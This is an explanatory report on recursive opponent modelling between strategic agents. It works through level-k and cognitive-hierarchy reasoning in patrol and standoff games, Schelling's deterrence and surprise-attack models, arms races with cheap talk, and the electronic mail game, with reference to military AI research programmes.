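# Recursive opponent modelling between strategic AI agents: level-k reasoning, opponent shaping and mutual deterrence

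## What it means to model an opponent who is modelling you

Recursive opponent modelling means choosing an action by predicting what an opponent will do, when the opponent is choosing in the same way. Economists and strategists have long studied it in people, and computer scientists now study it in language models and in programs that learn to play games. Two such agents may settle into stable behaviour, cycle through strategies without settling, or assume that the other reasons more deeply than it does. The outcome matters a good deal if each is trying to deter the other from attacking.

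Take an invented case. A coast has two channels, north and south, and one patrol boat. Each night a planning program on the defender's side picks the channel to guard, and a planning program on the intruder's side picks the channel to use. The intruder's program has a log that puts the boat in the north channel on eight of the last ten nights, so it picks south. The defender's program has the same log. It can work out that anyone with the log will come by the south, and so it sends the boat there. But the intruder's program can run that calculation too, in which case north is open again, unless the defender's program has allowed for this as well. What began as a prediction about a boat is now a prediction about a prediction, and neither program has an obvious place to stop. (A program's "beliefs" and "expectations" are simply the probabilities that enter its calculation.)

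Almost all the evidence on exchanges like this comes from mathematics, laboratory games and simulations, and hardly any from fielded military systems. The US military has published requests for research and accounts of trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought an "algorithmic theory of mind" for its Kallisti programme that would predict an adversary's behaviour from its beliefs, its risks and rewards, and the way it projects future states (DARPA, 2025). Using that last factor requires predicting the adversary's own predictions. An earlier DARPA notice, *Theory of Mind*, said the purpose was to help officials choose strategies for deterring adversaries or offering them incentives. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants software that finds predictive patterns in missile and satellite data, displays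 them within five seconds and can feed automated command systems. Trials so far have been less ambitious. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes wargames in which AI systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour. The systems were generating options for human commanders, which is still some way from two programs trying to predict each other.

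### Best responses, equilibria and two small games

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given one's beliefs about what the other side will do. If the intruder's program estimates an 80 per cent chance that the boat is in the north, its best response is to go south. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) describe it as an equilibrium in beliefs: each player makes a best response to its expectations, and those expectations are correct. Experience can make expectations correct, but in a first encounter players would have to reach correct expectations by reasoning alone, and Crawford and colleagues argue that in many games this reasoning is too complex for people.

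This report uses two games as test cases. The first, the patrol game, is based on the two channels. The intruder gets +1 and the defender −1 if the chosen route is unguarded, and the reverse if it is guarded. Each cell lists the intruder's payoff first.

| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| **Intruder goes north** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Intruder goes south** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

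No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium here, because the loser would rather have switched. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with set probabilities. In this equilibrium, each side picks each route half the time and earns 0 on average. Modelling an opponent who really does choose by coin toss is useless, because the opponent's choice can't be predicted.

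The standoff game is a version of the game of chicken. Each side presses or holds back. A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A presses** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

*Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno, 2016) points out that the defining feature of games with this ordering of payoffs is that the best reply is always the opposite of what the opponent does. There are therefore two pure equilibria, in which one side always presses and the other always holds back. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side presses with some probability. If B presses with probability p, A earns an average of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, by pressing and −p by holding back. These are equal when p is 0.1, so in the mixed equilibrium each side presses one time in ten. Both hold back in 81 per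 cent of plays and both press in 1 per cent, and each side averages −0.1.

The collision payoff of −10 is assumed, and nobody has measured it for a real confrontation. If it were −100 for each side, the equilibrium probability of pressing would fall to 0.01.

Mutual restraint, which most people would call successful deterrence, is not an equilibrium when the game is played once. If A is sure that B will hold back, A does better by pressing. A holds back only if it assigns at least a one in ten chance to B pressing. Better prediction can therefore make things worse, because an agent that could predict its opponent's restraint with certainty would have reason to exploit it.

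### Levels of reasoning and orders of belief

Equilibrium is a condition on the end state and doesn't specify how an agent would reason its way there. Level-k reasoning provides a procedure. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and modellers usually assume it chooses at random. From level 1 up, a level-k player best-responds to a level-(k−1) player. In the channel example, a defender that follows the habit in the log is at level 0, the intruder that goes south is at level 1, and the defender that follows it there is at level 2. The number of these "I think that you think" steps is the agent's depth of reasoning. Crawford and colleagues stress that level 0 need not describe any actual player. It is mostly the level-1 player's starting assumption about others, and estimates of its share among human subjects are usually zero or small. Most people are estimated to be at level 1 or 2,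 perhaps 3.

A level-k player has an odd picture of the world, in which everyone else stands exactly one step below. The cognitive hierarchy relaxes this. In the version of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a player who takes k steps best-responds to a mixture of all the lower steps, from 0 to k − 1. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution:

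f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The formula takes this form because each further step is thought to strain working memory more, so the ratio of each share to the one before, f(k)/f(k−1), should shrink as k grows, and here it equals τ/k. Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ between 1 and 2 account for results from nearly 100 games, and proposed 1.5 as a general-purpose figure. At that value, the formula puts about 22 per cent of players at step 0, 33 per cent at step 1, 25 per cent at step 2 and 13 per cent at step 3, with under 2 per cent beyond step 4.

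In the cognitive hierarchy, each player takes the true shares of the steps below its own and scales them up to sum to one. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025), which uses both models to measure how deeply language models reason, gives an example with τ at 1.5, where a step-2 player expects 40 per cent of opponents to be at step 0 and 60 per cent at step 1. By the same arithmetic, a step-3 player expects roughly 28, 41 and 31 per cent at steps 0, 1 and 2, which is closer to the true distribution. Expectations continue to improve with depth until an extra step changes almost nothing. In plain level-k reasoning they get worse, because a level-6 player, for example, expects every opponent to be at level 5, when hardly any are.

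Both models have limits as guides to a military adversary. The Poisson form is convenient, but Crawford and colleagues judge it too restrictive for some data sets. More seriously, τ describes a population of human subjects, while a commander or a program faces one opponent, whose depth may be far from 1.5.

Psychologists instead count orders of theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others believe. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines these orders through repeated games. A zero-order player learns which of its own actions have been rewarded and does not represent the opponent. A first-order player estimates the opponent's choices from past ones. A second-order player recognises that the opponent is tracking it, so it considers how its own move will change what the opponent expects. An order describes what an agent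 can represent, but the agent may reason less deeply on a given occasion if it judges the opponent to be simple.

### Deterrence as a second-order belief

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) described deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing its expectations of how one will behave. Deterrence therefore depends on more than one layer of belief. A holds back because of a first-order belief, its estimate of what B will do. B can influence that estimate only through words, deployments and visible preparations, and to choose them well it must predict what A will conclude from them. That prediction is a belief about A's belief. A knows that B gains by looking more resolute than it is, so A has reason to discount what it sees. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of America's pledge to fight for its allies, which the other side may not believe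 even if it is true.

In a version of the standoff game where B sees A's move before making its own, B threatens to press if A presses and promises to hold back otherwise. If A trusts the promise and believes B will carry out the threat with probability q, A expects to earn 1 − 11q by pressing and 0 by holding back. The threat therefore deters A when q exceeds 1/11. A small probability is enough because A loses much more in a collision than it gains by pressing unopposed.

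B's threat is hard to believe, though, because once A has pressed, B loses 10 by carrying it out and only 1 by backing down. If A expects B to make its best response then, A sets q at zero and presses. This is the problem of credibility, the degree to which the other side believes a threat or promise will be carried out. Schelling's remedies all work by changing what B will be able or willing to do later. A country can stake its honour on a response or place a trip wire across the enemy's path. When two drivers contest a right of way, each can threaten the other only with a collision, and a driver who visibly loses the power to brake makes that threat credible. An automated response that nobody can call off would have the same effect, provided the other side knows about it and believes it.

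Schelling also held that deterrence requires some common interest alongside the conflict. Both sides in the standoff game share an interest in avoiding the collision. The patrol game has no common interest, and its intruder cannot choose to stay at home, so there is nothing to deter. It is useful because it isolates the players' attempts to predict each other. A player in the patrol game loses by being predictable, but a player in the standoff gets the +1 if it can make the other side certain that it will press.

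### Settling, cycling and overthinking

When each side reasons about the other's reasoning, there may be a depth beyond which further steps no longer change the choice. Camerer and colleagues proved that in the cognitive hierarchy, once players at some step choose a pure equilibrium strategy, everyone at higher steps chooses it too. The next player up faces the same mixture of opponents as before, plus some who play the equilibrium strategy. That strategy was already a best response to the earlier mixture, and by definition it is a best response to itself. The patrol game has no pure equilibrium, so its choices cannot settle this way.

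The chain may instead cycle, as it did over the two channels. Camerer and colleagues give another example, a game in which firms decide whether to enter a market of limited size. Under plain level-k reasoning, each added level reverses the decision, so players at even levels enter in exactly the cases where players at odd levels stay out.

An agent overthinks when it reasons more levels deep than its opponent and earns less because of it. This can happen whether or not the chain settles. If the defender's program in the channel example just repeats its habit of guarding the north, an intruder that reasons all the way round to north again will usually meet the boat, while one that took a single step would have slipped past. The same thing happens in a guessing game where the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of all guesses between 0 and 100. The only equilibrium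 is for everyone to guess zero, but Camerer and colleagues report that group averages typically fall between 20 and 35, so a player who reasons down to zero loses to someone who guesses 18. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people stop reasoning early mainly because they expect others to do the same, though they call the evidence inconclusive.

### One decision or many rounds

An agent can model its opponent recursively within a single decision or while learning over repeated play, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. In a single decision, the agent works through the chain of reasoning once, before it acts and without feedback. Level-k models mostly describe this kind of behaviour, which Crawford and colleagues call initial responses. In repeated play, the agent acts, sees the result and adjusts, while its opponent adjusts to it. The agent may be a naive learner,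 which improves its own strategy as if the opponent were not learning, or it may practise opponent shaping, choosing its behaviour to influence what the opponent learns to do.

Crawford and colleagues write that players with enough experience of similar games tend strongly towards equilibrium. Learning algorithms do not necessarily do the same. They add that many interactions have poor precedents or none. A first crisis between two automated defence systems would have no real precedent, but the developers might have trained both systems on millions of simulated crises. In that case, the habits formed in training would determine each system's one real decision.

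When the cycle occurs within a single decision, an observer sees only the final actions, and whether the two sides collide depends on the depth of reasoning at which each happened to stop. When it occurs across many rounds, the sides' behaviour visibly alternates, and an observer may be able to step in. Repetition can also make restraint a best response. In a single standoff, if one side can count on the other to hold back, it has a reason to press. When the same two sides expect to meet again, each can make its future restraint depend on the other's restraint now, which gives both a reason to hold back.

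## Two military standoffs solved one level of reasoning at a time

Suppose the two sides in the standoff game meet once, with no history to learn from. Each reasons to some finite depth, then either presses or holds back. The payoffs are the same as before, with −10 for each side if both press.

### Odd and even levels

A level-0 side acts at random, so it presses half the time. A level-1 side that pressed against it would get +1 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −4.5. Holding back would average −0.5, so level 1 holds back. Level 2 expects level 1 to hold back, so it presses. Level 3 expects level 2 to press, so it holds back.

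| Level | What it expects | Average payoff from pressing | Average payoff from holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 0, pressing half the time | −4.5 | −0.5 | Holds back |
| 2 | Level 1, holding back | +1 | 0 | Presses |
| 3 | Level 2, pressing | −10 | −1 | Holds back |
| 4 | Level 3, holding back | +1 | 0 | Presses |

From level 1 on, odd levels hold back and even levels press, however long the chain, so the outcome depends on whether each side's level is odd or even. Two odd-level sides both hold back. An odd-level side and an even-level side, such as levels 1 and 2, reach one of the pure equilibria, and the even-level side gets the +1. When two level-2 sides meet, each is certain that it faces a level-1 side and calculates correctly from that mistaken belief, so they collide.

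Deeper reasoning is not an advantage in itself. A level-3 side facing a level-2 side correctly predicts that it will press, so its best move is to hold back and lose 1. A level-4 side facing the same opponent wrongly expects the restraint of a level-3 side, so it presses too and loses 10. This is overthinking in the sense defined earlier.

We can roughly estimate how often such collisions would occur by taking the shares of players at each level when the mean depth is 1.5 and assuming everyone uses plain level-k reasoning. Half of the level 0 players press, as do all players at levels 2, 4 and so on. Together they make up about 41 per cent of players, so two random players would collide about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in the mixed equilibrium.

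These results depend on what level 0 does. If level 0 holds back, level 1 presses and level 2 holds back, so the pattern reverses. Two level-2 sides are now safe, and two level-1 sides collide. Level 1 holds back if it thinks an unreasoning opponent presses more than one time in ten, the same threshold as before, and presses if it thinks the opponent does so less often. Two governments could easily differ on how often that is. If one assumes the other is cautious by default, while the other assumes the first's default is a coin toss, a level-1 side can collide with a level-2 side.

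### The same game with a cognitive hierarchy

In a cognitive hierarchy with a mean depth of 1.5, a step-2 player expects the mixture of opponents worked out earlier, with 40 per cent at step 0 and 60 per cent at step 1. Half of the step-0 players press and none of the step-1 players do, so it puts the chance of meeting a presser at 0.2. Its expected payoff is 1 − 11 × 0.2 = −1.2 from pressing and −0.2 from holding back, so it holds back, whereas a plain level-2 player would press.

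The estimate falls to 0.138 at step 3, 0.119 at step 4 and 0.114 at step 5, as each further step takes account of more players who hold back. But it can never fall below half the true share of step-0 players:

½ f(0) = ½ e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.112

Pressing pays only if the chance that the other side presses is below 0.1, so all players at step 1 or above hold back. Players at step 0 choose at random, so half of them press. If f(0) is the share of players at step 0, then 1 − ½ f(0), or 89 per cent, hold back and 11 per cent press. Camerer and colleagues use the same quantity to predict how many players will make the reasoned choice in a game where players gain by matching each other. In the standoff, both sides press in 1.2 per cent of meetings and both hold back in 79 per cent, which is close to the mixed equilibrium even though no player above step 0 randomises.

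Sides hold back because they fear a step-0 opponent, who doesn't calculate at all and may not exist. If nobody were at step 0 but everyone allowed for the possibility, everyone would hold back, and a side that learned nobody was at step 0 would have a reason to press. The 50 per cent rate of pressing is also an unmeasured assumption. Camerer and colleagues call random choice at step 0 a placeholder, and they adopted it partly because their statistical method fails if the model gives zero probability to a choice that some subject made.

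0.112 is only slightly above 0.1. Restraint holds at every step only if ½ e^(−τ) exceeds 0.1, which requires a mean depth τ below ln 5, or about 1.61. The table shows the result on either side of that value.

| Mean depth τ | Reasoning steps that press | Share of all players pressing | Meetings in which both press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 18% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | None | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1.8 | Step 4 only | 15% | 2.4% |
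| 2.5 | Step 3 only | 25% | 6.5% |

A population that reasons more deeply is safer at first, because fewer of its players press at random. Past a depth of 1.61, players at some step expect so many of those below them to hold back that pressing becomes the better choice. Players at higher steps then hold back again, because they expect some of those below them to press deliberately.

The result here also depends on the assumption about step 0, and assuming that step-0 players always hold back makes the game more dangerous. At a mean depth of 1.5, every higher step holds back only if step-0 players press at least 45 per cent of the time. If step-0 players never press, step 1 presses and all the steps above it hold back. A third of the population then presses, and both sides press in 11 per cent of meetings, about nine times as many as before.

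The two models also differ on whether a worse collision deters. Suppose each side loses 100 in a collision instead of 10. In the cognitive hierarchy, pressing is then worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a presser is below 0.01, and restraint lasts up to a mean depth of about 3.9. The larger loss changes nothing in plain level-k reasoning, because it can deter only a side that admits some chance of being wrong about its opponent. A level-2 side is certain that the other will hold back, so it presses however much it would lose in a collision.

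### How many steps people take

Experiments can test whether a mean depth of 1.5 is realistic. In *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, Stahl and Wilson (1994) studied games that subjects played once. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, reports that these subjects reasoned one or two steps deep or played an equilibrium strategy. In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) described five types of player with limited rationality and designed an experiment to detect them. The types differed in their model of the other players and in how well they could find the best choice given that model. Nagel's own experiments used a number-guessing game. In most sessions, almost half of the first choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and no more than 10 per cent of choices in any version of the game were at three steps or beyond.

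Camerer and colleagues then fitted the Poisson version to three collections of matrix games from earlier experiments and to two sets they ran themselves with students at Caltech and Pasadena City College. Subjects played without feedback, so they had no chance to learn. Across 60 game-by-game estimates, the median depth was 1.55, and the middle half ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Close to half of the estimates were above the critical value of 1.61, so these data don't establish whether people would show restraint at every step in the standoff.

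Of these games, market entry is probably the most similar to the standoff, because a player in it also gains by doing the opposite of what most others do. A single value for all the entry games was estimated at 0.73, which is well on the side of restraint. But a population that reasons so few steps ahead has many step-0 players, and in the standoff nearly a quarter of the population would press at random.

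Depth of reasoning also varied with the players and the task. In preliminary estimates, the Caltech students reasoned about half a step deeper than the community college students, and depth rose by about 0.7 between the first and second halves of a 22-game session. Mean depth was below 1 in unpublished data from games where players had to interpret each other's signals. Practised analysts might therefore reason deeply enough for some of them to press, but having to interpret an adversary's signals might make their reasoning shallower. Both inferences about defence staff are guesses, because the subjects were students playing for about a dollar a game.

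### The patrol game and the Normandy landings

In the patrol game, the chain needs some initial leaning at level 0, such as the boat's habit of guarding the north. It then runs as follows:

1. The intruder goes south, where the boat usually isn't.
2. The boat guards the south.
3. The intruder goes north.
4. The boat guards the north, which is where the chain began.

A level-5 intruder therefore does the same as a level-1 intruder. This chain repeats every four steps and the standoff's repeats every two, so the two sides never settle on stable choices in either case, however much further they reason.

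A cognitive hierarchy does stop the rotation. Suppose the mean depth is 1.5, step-0 boats guard the north four nights in five, and step-0 intruders choose at random. Intruders at steps 1 and 2 then go south, and those at higher steps go north. Boats at step 2 and above guard the south. The choices settle because each further step adds too few players to change the forecast. The result is still not an equilibrium, because about 65 per cent of boats guard the south and any intruder who knew that would go north.

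In 22 laboratory games with mixed equilibria, Camerer and colleagues found that the hierarchy predicted behaviour only slightly better than equilibrium did. When people each make a definite choice but reason to different depths, their choices as a group can look much like random ones. A defender who faces the same opponent every night has a better chance of detecting that opponent's habit.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, applied this kind of limited reasoning to a real deception, the Allies' feint at Calais before the 1944 Normandy landings. Crawford's lecture slides, *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, present the choice as a lopsided patrol game, with the Allies' payoff listed first here.

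| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1, +1 | +2, −2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

Calais is closer to England, so an undefended Calais is the bigger prize. The numbers in the slides exaggerate the difference to make the structure clear and are not estimates of what was at stake.

Because of this tilt, level-1 players have a better option even if level 0 chooses at random. Level-1 Allies attack Calais, which earns an average of 0.5 against 0 for Normandy. Level-1 Germans defend Calais, which earns them an average of 0 against −0.5 for Normandy. Level-2 Allies expect to find the Germans at Calais and switch to Normandy, while level-2 Germans expect the attack at Calais and stay there. When both sides reason at level 2, the Allies therefore get the result they wanted. At level 3, the Germans move to Normandy.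 At level 4, the Allies go back to Calais, and at level 5 both sides repeat their level-1 choices.

Standard equilibrium reasoning does not explain the feint, which Crawford models as a message that takes no resources to send. The two sides' interests are directly opposed, so if a message could move the German defences, the Allies would send it whenever it was false. Knowing this, the Germans would ignore it, and the Allies would gain nothing by sending it. Crawford therefore lets some players on either side be boundedly rational, while fully rational players take that possibility into account. Some Germans may believe what they see, which makes lying worthwhile. A German who expects a lie will do the reverse of what the message suggests, and an Allied planner who expects that has a reason to tell the truth. In some of Crawford's main cases, there is a single equilibrium without randomising,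 in which rational players exploit the boundedly rational ones and are not fooled themselves.

The payoffs also affect where the Allies should feint. If the Germans were sure to believe the message, the Allies would do best to feint at Normandy and take an undefended Calais for +2. The historical plan, a feint at Calais, earns more if enough Germans ignore the message and guard Calais anyway, as level-1 and level-2 Germans do in the chain above. If everyone who ignores the message guards Calais, the historical plan is better as long as the chance of facing a believer is below two thirds.

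The model's logic may extend to announcements of resolve in a standoff, which also require little sacrifice. If some opponents will believe them, even a government that intends to back down has a reason to make them. But Crawford built the model for a single operation whose outcome he already knew.

### Choosing the assumptions after the outcome

A critic could say the same of level-k models in general. If both sides in a standoff press, the analyst can call them two level-2 players, or two level-1 players who each assumed the other was cautious. If both hold back, the analyst can call them two level-1 players. Every outcome fits some pair of depths, so an analyst who chooses the depths and the level-0 behaviour after seeing the outcome can explain any result without having predicted it.

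Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested a version of this objection in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* One of their games was hide and seek, which is essentially the patrol game. In experiments of this type the hiding places carry labels, some of which stand out. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri had earlier explained results from such games with a level-k model. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues reasoned that if level 0 responds only to the labels, it should stay the same in any game that uses them. They therefore had people play hide and seek, a game that rewards matching and a game that rewards not matching, all with the same labels. This let them derive predictions without deciding beforehand which label stood out, and the results did not match those predictions. They also showed that finding a plausible level-k model that fits the hide-and-seek data is weak evidence for the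 theory, because the search is likely to succeed even when the theory is false. Crawford defended the earlier model in *"Fatal attraction" and level-k thinking in games with non-neutral frames*, disputing their interpretation of the results.

The more persuasive reply is to fix the assumptions in advance. Camerer and colleagues kept level 0 random throughout, estimated the mean depth of reasoning from four of their five data sets, and used it to forecast the fifth, repeating this for each set. The forecasts were only slightly less accurate than a model fitted to the data set itself. They had a smaller average squared error than equilibrium in all five sets, by a wide margin in one set of matrix games (0.034 against 0.204) and by almost nothing in the entry games (0.0046 against 0.0049). A player who best-responded to them would have earned between 17 and 71 per cent of the extra money available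 to someone who knew exactly how the others had chosen. A player who best-responded to the equilibrium forecast would have earned at most 39 per cent, and would have lost money in one data set.

The model also failed in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many subjects chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of thinking steps leads to. The best fit for those games had a mean depth of zero, and Camerer and colleagues left them out when they estimated a common mean depth for the set.

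These successes answer the objection that the model can fit anything, at least for abstract games in which a random level 0 is a natural choice. They are weaker evidence for a military crisis, where borders, past clashes and declared red lines act as labels, and where the results of Hargreaves Heap and colleagues suggest that level 0 is hard to specify. The forecasts also concern the proportion of a crowd that will make each choice. In the standoff, a planner using the plain level-k model would need to know whether a particular opponent's depth of reasoning is odd or even, which an estimate of the mean depth does not show.

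## The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In the standoff game, the best reply to pressing is to hold back, so each added level of reasoning reverses the choice. But if striking first is an advantage, the best reply to an expected attack is to attack sooner, so each added level pushes towards war. Schelling's example in *The Strategy of Conflict* is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar does, and either belief is a reason to fire first.

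Schelling (1958) first presented the argument in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He asked whether fears of this kind could multiply a small initial chance of attack, even between two players who understand their predicament.

In Schelling's model, fear of the other side's fear does not gradually raise the risk of attack when information is public. Each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 0.2 for each and the other side plans to wait, planning to wait is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4. Both sides can work this out, so both plan to wait, and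 fear adds nothing to the original risk. If the chance is 0.8, planning to wait is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, even if the other side plans to wait, so both attack. War becomes certain once the chance rises above 0.5.

The multiplier returns when fear raises the probability of attack by degrees. For example, a nervous burglar is more likely to shoot, which makes the householder more nervous too. An imperfect warning system can have the same effect. If operators set it to miss fewer real attacks, it will also mistake more seagulls for bombers. A side that fears an attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to strike by mistake and gives the other side reason to act on weaker evidence too. In Schelling's model, both sides end up running more risk than they would if they could agree on their settings. If they are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical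 systems, and surprise is worth less than peace, they would do best with no warning system. They would struggle to enforce an agreement on settings, because neither can see how much evidence the other will require in an emergency.

### How a small fear grows

Fear can also build by degrees when each side has private information about its own motives. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

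Each side has a cost x of attacking, which only that side knows and which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.9. A side with a negative x gains by attacking and will do so whatever it expects. The other 90 per cent of possible sides prefer peace. Waiting costs nothing if the other side waits too, and d if the other side attacks. A side that puts the chance of an attack at p therefore expects waiting to cost d times p, and it attacks if x is lower than that. Since x is spread evenly over a range of length 1, the chance that it falls below dp is 0.1 + dp:

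p(next) = 0.1 + d · p, up to a maximum of 1

The recursion starts at p = 0.1, which counts only the sides that would attack anyway. The next step adds the sides that would attack out of fear of that group, and each later step adds those that would attack out of fear of the enlarged group.

| Steps of reasoning | Chance that a side attacks, d = 0.5 | Chance that a side attacks, d = 0.95 | Chance that neither attacks, d = 0.95 |
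|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.285 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.371 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.198 | 0.603 | 16% |
| 13 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0% |

The formula has a fixed point at 0.1/(1 − d). When d is 0.5, p levels off at 0.2, so mutual fear doubles the risk. When d is 0.95, the fixed point would be 2, which is impossible for a probability, so p keeps rising until it reaches 1 at the thirteenth step. Whenever d is above 0.9, every side attacks, although nine in ten would have preferred peace.

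Stopping the recursion early can therefore prevent a war that full recursion produces. If both sides take one step and then act, there is a 65 per cent chance that neither attacks. Each side assumes a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack, when the true figure is 19.5 per cent, and this shared mistake keeps both safer. The arrangement is unstable because a side that noticed the true figure would do better by attacking in a few more cases, so each has an incentive to think one step further than the other.

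The protection also depends on where the reasoning begins, because shallow reasoning helps only sides that start from trust. Suppose instead that each side starts by assuming the other will certainly attack. With d at 0.5, the chance of attack then falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on its way to 0.2, so a side that stops early is more likely to attack than one that keeps reasoning. With d at 0.95, the chance stays at 1 however far each side reasons.

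### An arms race between governments that don't want one

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives a general version of this logic. Two governments each decide whether to build new weapons. Building costs c, which only the government itself knows, and brings a gain of µ if the other government doesn't build. A government that stays unarmed loses d if the other builds. Any government with a cost below µ builds whatever the other does, and the rest would prefer that neither build. The illustration with d at 0.95 is a special case in which c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, µ is 0.1 and the loss that the paper calls d is 1.05.

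Their main result depends on what they call the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less, the condition is

F(c) · d ≥ c, for every possible c

The left side is what a government with cost c expects to lose by staying unarmed if every government with a lower cost builds. The right side is its cost of building. If the loss is at least as large as the cost for every cost in the range, the fear always spreads to the next government, and an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium. This holds however small µ is. With d still at 1.05 and µ cut to 0.01, only one government in a hundred would build regardless, but the chance of building still rises from 0.010 to 0.020 to 0.031, and it reaches 1 at the forty-first step.

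An even spread of costs satisfies the condition, given their assumption that every government prefers to arm if it is sure the other will. A spread in which low costs are rare can violate it. In the earlier illustration, suppose 10 per cent of sides would attack anyway and all the others had costs above 0.1. The first step of fear would lead only sides with costs below 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 to attack. There are none, so the recursion stops. The danger therefore depends on a continuous range of types, each slightly less aggressive than the last, through which fear can spread. An outside analyst would find it very hard to tell whether a real pair of governments fits that description.

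### What talking can repair

Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments exchange messages before they decide. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs. It is not obvious that they should help, because every government wants the other to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a motive to sound peaceful. Even if the tougher governments all admitted to being hawks and the gentler ones all said they were doves, an arms race would still be certain.

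They found an equilibrium in which the talk does carry information. It divides governments into three groups by their cost of arming. Very tough governments, with the lowest costs, say "Dove" so that they can arm against an opponent that doesn't. Normal governments, with the highest costs, say "Dove" sincerely. Fairly tough governments, in between, say "Hawk" because they care most about matching what the other side does, and the message guarantees a match. If both governments say "Hawk", they recognise each other as tough but not determined to arm, and neither arms. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm.

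With the illustration's values of µ = 0.1 and d = 1.05, their equations imply that 27 per cent of governments are very tough, 20 per cent are fairly tough and 53 per cent are normal.

| Governments that meet | Messages | Result | Share of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal | Dove, Dove | Neither builds | 28% |
| Two fairly tough | Hawk, Hawk | Neither builds | 4% |
| Normal and very tough | Dove, Dove | Only the very tough one builds | 28% |
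| Two very tough | Dove, Dove | Both build | 7% |
| Fairly tough and either other kind | Hawk, Dove | Both build | 32% |

Without talk, both governments would build every time, but with it, neither builds in about 32 per cent of meetings. The figure rises to 52 per cent if µ is 0.01 and 77 per cent if µ is 0.001, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100 per cent as µ approaches zero. The drawback is that normal governments sometimes trust a very tough one and end up outgunned. Any equilibrium in which talk helps prevent the arms race carries this risk, because a government that is certain to arm will never choose to reveal it.

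They read Britain as a sincere dove in 1912, when it tried to halt the naval race with Germany, and Hitler as an insincere one in 1935, when he signed a naval accord that he did not intend to keep. These interpretations were made long afterwards, and they illustrate the model without testing it. A different kind of model gives some support to the general point. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) gave threatened states more options than backing down or standing firm, and an adversary's cheap talk could again change beliefs about its intentions.

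Cheap talk works here because the problem is uncertainty about what the other side wants. Baliga and Sjöström say that it cannot fix a faulty warning system, which may set off an attack that neither government wants. Cheap talk also does not help when the advantage of striking first is so large that each side would attack even if it expected the other to wait.

### When confirmations are not enough

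The governments in that model receive every message, but in *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) studied what happens when any message may get lost. Two generals want to attack a common enemy together, but only if the enemy is weak. They lack common knowledge, where both know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, uses a version with simple payoffs. If the enemy is weak and both generals attack, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2, and staying put earns 0. The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only general A learns which. If it is weak, A's computer sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Suppose one message in a hundred does. The reasoning then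 runs as follows:

1. B has received nothing. The enemy is almost certainly strong, so B stays put.
2. A's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went missing or the reply did. The first is slightly likelier, at 50.3 per cent, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. If the message went missing, B stays put and A would lose 2 by attacking. Even if B were sure to attack in the other case, A's average from attacking would be about −0.5, so A stays put.
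3. B has received one message, and no answer has come to the confirmation. The odds are the same as they were for A, so B stays put too.

The argument repeats at every later message. When the enemy is weak, the computers exchange about a hundred messages on average before one gets lost, and still neither general ever attacks.

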